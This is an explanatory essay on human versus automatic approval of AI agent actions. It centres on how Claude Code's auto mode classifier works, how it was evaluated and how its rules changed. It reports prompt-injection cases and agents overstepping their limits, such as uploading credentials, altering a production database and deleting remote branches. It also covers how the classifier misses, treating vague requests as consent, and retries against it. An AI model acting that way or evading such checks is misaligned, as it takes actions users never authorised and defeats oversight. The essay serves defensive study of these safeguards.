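# When AI agent actions can move from human approval to automatic approval

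## What an approval gate does and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets it act on the world, for example by running a command, changing a record or sending a message. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the outcome to plan the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as what makes a system an agent, and places approval checkpoints in the harness rather than in the model.

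An approval gate is a point in an agent's loop where a proposed action waits until someone or something, usually the user, approves it. People are slow at this, and they can get worse with practice. A person who has approved a hundred harmless requests may well approve the next one without reading it, a loss of attention called approval fatigue. Some organisations therefore move certain groups of actions from human to automatic approval, which is called promotion, and keep the option to move them back, which is called demotion. Whether a promotion makes sense depends on how often the actions do harm, how severe each harm is, what share of the harm a reviewer would have caught, and what the reviewer's time is worth. The calculation is simple, but these quantities are hard to estimate reliably.

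### Where a gate can stand

Suppose a software team asks an agent to tidy up a database. The model writes a request to delete a table of temporary orders. The request is only text, so nothing has happened yet. The harness checks the tool's name and arguments against its rules, which require a person to approve deletions. It halts the loop and shows an engineer a prompt. When she approves, the harness sends the command, the database deletes the table, and a success message goes back to the model.

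That gate comes before the action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent engineering, describes two other common arrangements. The gate can come after the action, so that the agent does the work and a person inspects the result before it becomes final. Here the harness might rename the table and delete it only after the engineer has checked. The gate can also apply only when a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or low confidence. A gate after the action is of little use for an email to a customer, which can't be recalled once sent, and a gate triggered by warning signs can miss risks that its list of signs doesn't cover.

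Even a gate in the right place can fail if the reviewer sees too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. If the approval prompt shows only the next step, the reviewer sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, and has no reason to object.

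A routing rule determines whether a proposed action runs automatically, goes to a reviewer or is refused. The delegation policy is the full set of routing rules in force, together with their scope, their owner and the conditions for changing them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order of evaluation: deny rules apply first and override all others, allow rules then let low-risk actions run, and a person decides the rest.

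Rules like these apply to action classes, which are groups of actions that a rule treats alike, such as edits inside one project folder. Huang and Zhou sort actions by impact (how much damage a mistake would do) and reversibility (whether anyone can undo the action). *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses the same two properties to define three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS also asks for timeouts, so that if a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the agent passes the request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.

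Whether an action can be undone depends on more than the command. For example, deleting the orders table can be undone if last night's backup exists and somebody has checked that it restores.

A team can take the engineer out of the approval gate in two ways. It can remove the review by writing an allow rule that lets deletions run unread. Or it can replace the engineer with an automated reviewer, a second model or program that reads each request and approves or denies it. The engineer stops getting prompts in both cases, but an automated reviewer may still catch a bad deletion, and the team can measure how often it does.

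Published scales of agent autonomy do not show which of these has happened. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, who can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. It treats the level as a design decision separate from capability, so the same model could work at any of the five. In this scheme the user may be a human or another AI agent, so an agent whose user is an approver may have no person looking at its requests.

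A team can test a new rule in a shadow run before relying on it. The team logs the rule's decisions without acting on them, while the engineer keeps deciding whether to approve each action. After 500 deletions, the team can compare the rule's decisions with the engineer's. This shows how often the two agree, but the engineer may be wrong. After the team moves the actions to automatic approval, it can check the rule with a sampled audit, in which a person reviews a random share of the actions that ran automatically.

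### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer, human or automated, can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
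| Harmless actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All actions | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The miss rate here is 2 in 10, or 20%. The false-block rate is 20 in 990, about 2%. The reviewer made the right call 978 times, an accuracy of 97.8%.

A one-line script that approves everything would be right about all 990 harmless actions, so its accuracy would be 99.0%, higher than the reviewer's, despite a miss rate of 100%. This happens whenever harmful actions are rare enough, because accuracy then depends almost entirely on the harmless ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves more generally that a weighted average of several scores can always rank one system above another that is better on the dimension that matters most. The paper, which is purely theoretical, proposes setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error and comparing averages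 only among the systems that meet every limit.

When harmful actions are rarer, a larger share of alarms are also false. The reviewer in the table stops 20 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones, or 2.5 false alarms per catch. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, there would be about 25 false alarms per catch. People who have to investigate those alarms will soon expect them to be false.

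### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes through, d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches (one minus the miss rate), and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, the organisation pays c every time and still suffers the harm that slips past, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtract the second from the first and what remains is p × d × L − c. Review pays when

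p × d × L > c.

This rule builds on an older cost-loss model, which assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. Under that model, an answer goes to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability forecasts, describes the model, whose sources go back to the 1970s. Lonkar adds an error rate that remains after review. If that rate is p × (1 − d), Lonkar's condition is the inequality above.

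If p = 0.001, L = $5,000 and c = $1, one action in a thousand causes a $5,000 loss, so the expected loss per unreviewed action is $5. A $1 review prevents an average of $4.50 of that loss if d = 0.9, but only 50 cents if d = 0.1. The review saves more than it costs only when d is above 0.2.

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Expected loss that remains | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
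| Review with d = 0.1 | $1.00 | $4.50 | $5.50 |
| Review with d = 0.9 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 |

A low d may be a reason to find a better reviewer rather than to scrap review. The poor reviewer in the middle row costs 50 cents more per action than no review, but scrapping review leaves the organisation at $5.00 when it could get to $1.50. The better reviewer could be a person with better information or an automated reviewer that catches more. A cheap automated reviewer can also be worth using with a mediocre catch rate. At two cents a review and d = 0.5, the total is $2.52.

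*READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can deploy agents, shows how much d matters by varying the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering the rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 0.80, 311 of the study's 496 policies met their target only by sending every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

A dollar per review is a plausible cost. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At $100 an hour, those times cost 45 cents and $1.07, not counting the interruption. The slower reviews also had fewer unsafe approvals, so an organisation cannot set c and d independently.

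The value of d also varies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers who skim are weighing effort against benefit, and that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. A d measured in a short test with many harmful cases may therefore overstate how much the same reviewer catches at work, where such cases are rare. More direct evidence about d comes from measurements of how much human approvers catch in practice.

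The inequality also leaves out the harmless actions that a reviewer blocks. If f is the false-block rate and B the cost of one wrongly blocked action, the gain from review falls by a further (1 − p) × f × B. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the conventional prompt refused 10 of 120 harmless requests, about 8%. At that rate, the good reviewer's net gain of $3.50 an action disappears once B exceeds about $42. The real rate may well be lower where people do not expect half the requests to be attacks. A wrongful refusal costs almost nothing if the agent tries another route, but can cost far more than $42 if it halts a night's work.

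Because p, d, L and c are constant within an action class, the rule requires reviewing either every action in the class or none. The results therefore depend heavily on how the classes are defined. Suppose 900 of 1,000 shell commands are harmless file listings and the other 100 each have a 1% chance of doing harm. The average p is still 0.001, and reviewing all 1,000 costs $1,000. Reviewing only the risky 100 costs $100 and catches just as many harmful commands.

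Part of a uniform class may still be worth reviewing because errors can spread when an agent builds later actions on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a term that makes each additional unreviewed action add more harm than the one before. In its worked example, where the harm from one action is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. Without the spreading term, the best policy would be to review none.

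### How much a clean record proves

The usual evidence for estimating p, the true rate of harm, is a run of actions in which nothing went wrong. If the actions are independent, the chance of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, with ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, gives a bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. At 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact formula for any confidence level.

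Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a risk of anything from 0.4% to 12%.

For agents, the rule can be combined with the break-even condition to estimate how long a record an action class needs before promotion. A $1 review with d = 0.9 stops being worth its cost when p falls below c ÷ (d × L), which is 1 in 4,500 if L is $5,000. Getting the upper bound on p that low takes 3 × 4,500 = 13,500 actions without a failure, or 270 days at 50 reviews a day. Reversibility shortens the record needed. If a tested backup cuts the loss to $50, the requirement falls a hundredfold to 135 actions, which takes less than three days.

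These counts are easy to inflate. Lonkar calculates that it takes about 2,995 error-free cases to bound the error rate at 0.1%, but warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials can badly understate the uncertainty. A thousand edits by one agent to one codebase in an afternoon have the same problem. The count must also include harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. These are failures by the agent even though no harm follows, and leaving them out makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

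An upper bound is also a poor substitute for p. Thirty clean actions give a bound of 10%, and putting 10% into the break-even formula with L = $5,000 makes a review look worth $450, a figure that reflects the short record more than the agent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a cautious bound in a later decision can backfire. They prefer to start with an explicit prior estimate, based on everything already known, and update it with the data. Their objection applies to the figure of 13,500 above, which relies on the clean record alone. A team with long experience of a very similar action class could reasonably promote sooner, while a team that has just switched its agent to a new model has less evidence than its count of clean actions suggests.

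## How Claude Code's auto mode replaced permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own machine. Until August 2026, its usual default was to ask the user for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Auto mode is an automated reviewer that answers most of these prompts in the user's place.

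### How users had already loosened the gate

An approval rate can't show on its own whether people read what they approve. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took the 93% figure to mean that the human check had become a formality, but the figure can't prove that. Anthropic notes for comparison that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently willing to say no. This is only limited evidence that they read permission requests, because people turn down plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, and they have much less to disagree with in a request to run the tests.

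Settings files are better evidence, because they record decisions to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python or Node. Allowing Python is in practice nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can delete files, read passwords and open network connections. About 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which left hardly any human review in those sessions for auto mode to replace.

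People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does from when it starts until it next stops.

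Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but Anthropic also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction, and beginners approve each step partly because that is the product's default. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

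Interruptions also probably don't serve the same purpose as approvals. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous command is not among the five causes Anthropic lists, although "excessive" may cover some cases. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which is too late for anything irreversible.

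### One command on its way through auto mode

Before auto mode, users who were tired of permission prompts could use a sandbox or bypass mode. A sandbox isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine, but the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no upkeep but gives no protection. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented auto mode as a middle path but still recommended running it in isolated environments.

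Anthropic drew on a log of its agents' misbehaviour when designing auto mode. In one case an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credentials to an internal computing cluster, and in another it tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, where an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would have approved. It tuned auto mode to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes. It also names two other threats: prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and a model with goals of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice. The defence against all four threats is to block the action.

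In one entry in the log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the version-control system, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server (the remote), or both. The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a pattern to match the ones to delete, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

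In tier 1, auto mode compares the command with the user's allow rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search. A deletion isn't on the fixed list. A user's rule allowing every shell command, or every Python command, would normally let the deletion through, so auto mode suspends such rules while it is on. Narrower rules stay in force, but Git deletes a remote branch through its push command with an extra option, so a user who has allowed all pushes may have allowed remote deletions too. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through without review, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to review even if a rule allows them.

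Tier 2 approves file edits inside the project folder because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. A deletion on a shared server doesn't qualify, so the command goes to tier 3, which handles everything else: shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, then decides whether the command may run. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

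The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's prose or tool results. In the branch case, it sees the request to clean up and the deletion command, but not the list of branches or any claim by the agent that they were safe to delete. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because a capable model can produce persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It withholds tool results because they can contain hostile instructions.

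If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results. Before settling on this design, Anthropic tried adding the tool results and the agent's prose, but the classifier performed worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the prose and tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

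Under its instructions, the classifier judges a command by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count, and a chain of commands counts as one action. The classifier then checks the action against more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without grounds, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published on launch day, includes extracts from the rules. One of them, "Git Destructive", names the deletion of remote branches, so the command matches that rule.

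The classifier next checks the exceptions, which at launch covered harmless cases such as installing packages that the project already declares or pushing to the session's own working branch. None of them applies here, so the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action. Anthropic tells it to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. The user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" without mentioning the remote, and the loss could be permanent, so the classifier should block the command.

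It reaches that verdict in two stages. In stage 1, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. The small share of actions that stage 1 flags go to stage 2, where the same model reasons step by step before answering. Its input differs from stage 1 only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the computation from stage 1.

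When stage 2 blocks the deletion, the agent gets the denial as if it were the command's output. The denial comes with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not work around the block. The agent might then list the branches and ask the user which ones to delete. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. In March 2026, it ended the run if no user was present.

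Because the denial is returned to the agent, a false block usually requires only one retry, and users may rarely notice it. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false denials.

Auto mode has two further checks besides the classifier. A separate probe scans what tools return before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe and then steer the agent into an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that has never read the attacker's text. The other check covers subagents, which are agents that do part of the work for the main agent. A subagent receives its task from the main agent where a user's message would normally be, so all its actions look authorised. To prevent this, auto mode checks the task at the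 handover, and it reviews the subagent's actions again at the end. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, says the handover check was added in version 2.1.178.

### What the first evaluation established

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees, used to measure how often auto mode interferes with ordinary work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, many of them disguised.

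| | False-block rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2 makes auto mode usable by reducing false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier examples, Stage 1 alone would raise about 91 false alarms for every harmful action it caught, while the full pipeline would raise about five.

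Adding stage 2 raises the miss rate on the overeager set from 6.6% to 17%. Stage 2 runs only on actions that stage 1 has flagged, so it can release a harmful action but can't catch one that stage 1 missed. The increase therefore comes from harmful actions that stage 1 flagged and stage 2, the slower and more careful check, then released. These actions make up about three fifths of all misses on the overeager set and a slightly larger share on the synthetic leaks.

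In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it recognized that a force-push would overwrite the history of a shared branch, but it counted the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent, though the request didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the next. It could easily have made this mistake in the branch example if the user had agreed an hour earlier to delete one remote branch. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

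This is also where a human approver has an advantage, because the user knows what they wanted, while the classifier has to infer it from a few short messages. The advantage disappears if the user doesn't read the permission prompt.

The 17% itself is a rough estimate. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. The standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 52), or about 5 percentage points, and Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true miss rate could thus be one in eleven or nearly one in three. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harm costs $5,000, the loss that remains after review is somewhere between 47 cents and $1.49 per action. Getting the estimate to within 3 points either way would take about 600 cases. (The figure for stage 1 is odd in another way. A rate of 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52,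 so it may be an average over several runs.)

Apart from sampling error, the 52 cases are limited because they all come from one company and include only actions that somebody noticed. The set leaves out overeager actions that looked reasonable enough for everyone to miss, and an automated reviewer might well miss those too. Anthropic also used the same set to tune stage 1 and to choose what the classifier receives, so the results probably make the design look slightly better than it is. The synthetic set is large enough to give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but that interval applies only to leaks that Anthropic generated for the test.

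An agent can try a forbidden action several times before auto mode calls a person. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that tried three variants would succeed 43% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the classifier will tend to treat similar commands alike, so the attempts are surely not independent. The agent is also instructed not to try. Still, the miss rate per action understates the risk from an agent that persists, and according to the documentation, a single allowed action between blocked attempts resets the count of three.

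Whether 17% is good enough depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise bypass all prompts, and arguably a step back for people who read every prompt carefully. The company advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. The March evaluation included no human approvers, so it couldn't measure how many users were in each group. Anthropic later ran a study with 1,053 paid testers to find out what people catch.

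Willison, a software developer, objected to the whole approach. He doesn't trust a reviewer built on a language model to stop prompt injection, because it may give different answers to the same question. He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. He also found a gap in the default rules, which allow the agent to install the packages a project declares. On launch day, an attack through LiteLLM, a widely used Python package, had just shown that a declared package can be malicious. A classifier that missed fewer dangerous actions would still allow the installation, because the rules permit it. Users can also run auto mode inside a sandbox, which Anthropic recommends in its documentation as an extra layer of defence.

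### How the design has changed since

Anthropic has changed the rules many times since March 2026, loosening some and tightening others. At launch, the classifier blocked any push directly to a project's main branch, because such a push skips review by colleagues. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes to that branch, and version 2.1.211 allowed pushes to almost any branch of the repository in use. These changes moved a whole class of actions to automatic approval, though the classifier still checks what each push contains. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic began blocking attempts to merge code that no human has approved, disable tests that guard security, or delete anything whose location the classifier can't determine from the conversation.

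Other changes limit what counts as consent. Auto mode now blocks a few actions, such as sending private data outside, even if the user permits them. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For other dangerous actions, Anthropic now requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Permission to force-push, for example, must name the branch. By default, each approval covers only one action. These requirements address the model's typical mistake, which was misjudging vague consent, but the same kind of model still has to apply them.

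The classifier also now gets more facts. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs a status check and tells the classifier whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. This information comes from the harness rather than the agent, so the agent has no chance to argue its case. The agent is now told less about why a command was denied, and in most sessions it is given only the name of the rule.

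Runs without a user have become more permissive. In March, repeated denials ended such a run. Now auto mode still blocks forbidden actions, but the agent keeps working and can go on proposing them until the run ends.

Anthropic went back to human approval for one class of commands, those that delete a critical folder such as the user's home directory or the root of the file system. Earlier versions of auto mode left these to the classifier. Since version 2.1.281, auto mode in the terminal asks the user by default. If nobody answers within two minutes, it refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with something else. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

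## The evidence for making auto mode the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. A week earlier, it had announced the change and claimed that auto mode matched or beat manual review by an average user on every measure it tested. The average user is a reasonable comparison because a default mostly affects people who never change their settings, though an engineer who reads every command carefully would be a harder standard to beat. Manual review was also getting weaker, because the share of command-line users with their own allow rules for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

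Anthropic ran or arranged all the tests in the announcement. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and analysed flagged sessions from its own users. It also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot, and commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, another outside company. Anthropic mentions internal red-teaming, in which staff attack their own system, but gives no figures. Of the published results, only the tester study and the session analysis compare auto mode with human approval, so the claim about every measure rests on those two comparisons.

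### What 1,053 testers caught

The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Auto mode judged the same commands.

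The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
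| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's. So the commands that auto mode missed were probably hard for people to catch too, and multiplying the two miss rates would overstate how much a second check adds.

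In the earlier cost example, a human review at the testers' catch rate would be worth about 68 cents per action, more than the 45 cents a quick review costs. When auto mode is already checking the action, the same review is worth only about 3 cents.

Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is 116 commands, all of which the study's designers considered clearly dangerous.

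It's harder to judge how far the testers' 13.6% applies to real users. They were working on someone else's code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose own database is at risk. But people who know they're being evaluated tend to pay more attention. The testers' skills also matter, because someone who can't read shell commands can't spot a dangerous one. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text, but the chart Willison reproduced labels them developers.

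The gap is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were well off in either direction. If programmers protecting their own code caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, still far below 89%. Some people surely do better than that.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so part of the drop may reflect who was still being tested rather than how tired they were.

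Fatigue also explains only a small part of the gap between people and auto mode. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts to keep users fresh might raise their catch rate only to about 17%.

The study probably also tested auto mode on cases that are easier for it. In March, the classifier's typical mistake was to treat a vague request as consent. A command swapped into a session at an arbitrary point has little to do with what the user asked for, so the classifier is less likely to mistake the request for consent. The 89% is good evidence of how well auto mode catches obvious dangers, but it may catch a much smaller share of actions that go somewhat beyond a real request.

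The published results also lack a false-block rate for either reviewer, which matters because a program that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Auto mode clearly doesn't do that, since Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on employees' tool calls in March, but that was an earlier version. More recently, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll software company, contained a denial. This figure counts correct and mistaken denials together, so it can't establish Gusto's interpretation that the classifier is useful without slowing people down.

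### Serious harm in flagged sessions

The second comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

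Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode had the lower share at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the pipeline flags as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions involve serious unrequested harm in each mode, and the pipeline flags all 10. If it flags 159 of every 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 417 under auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The pipeline could flag more auto mode sessions because they run longer and may contain more to flag. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and the share flagged, neither of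 which is in the announcement.

Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users who followed Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand did their most dangerous work, in which a mistake could easily reach severity 7, under manual approval. One Gusto engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Dividing tasks this way would make manual approval look worse than it is.

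The two groups may also have used different models. Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode with several older models, according to its current documentation, so the manual group may include weaker agents that make more mistakes.

The per-session comparison of 6.3% against 2.4% may understate auto mode's advantage. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to include a harmful one, and the gap per action would be wider.

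Having a model do the grading adds another uncertainty. The announcement doesn't report how often its grades agreed with a person's. The transcript may also have revealed to the grader which mode the user was in, and a model related to the classifier could miss the same kinds of harm. Still, unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people's own projects and actions that an agent really proposed. The comparison makes it less likely that the test environment alone explains the testers' poor performance, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratio.

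### Two outside tests of resistance to attacks

Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, using three datasets that covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded and recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the user's environment. Apollo retested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

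On this held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new rate would be 6% plus 2% of the remaining 88%, or just under 8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

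The retest doesn't show whether the classifier now blocks more harmless actions. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions of every kind, and the announcement doesn't give a false-block rate from before or after the change. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios to test resistance to prompt injection, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The company also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in Full Access mode and in Auto-review mode, where an automated reviewer answers approval requests.

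| Agent and permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the result of zero successful attacks. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most about two attacks left to stop. Auto-review had many more to stop, and successful attacks on Codex fell from 137 to 42 out of 720 when it was on. The results therefore show that these Claude models resisted this set of attacks very well, but they are weak evidence about which of the two automated reviewers is better.

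Several details affect the comparison between the companies. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the reported results, so the attacks should, if anything, have been more effective against other Claude models. It gave both agents the same browser tools, which it had built itself, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned text. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement.

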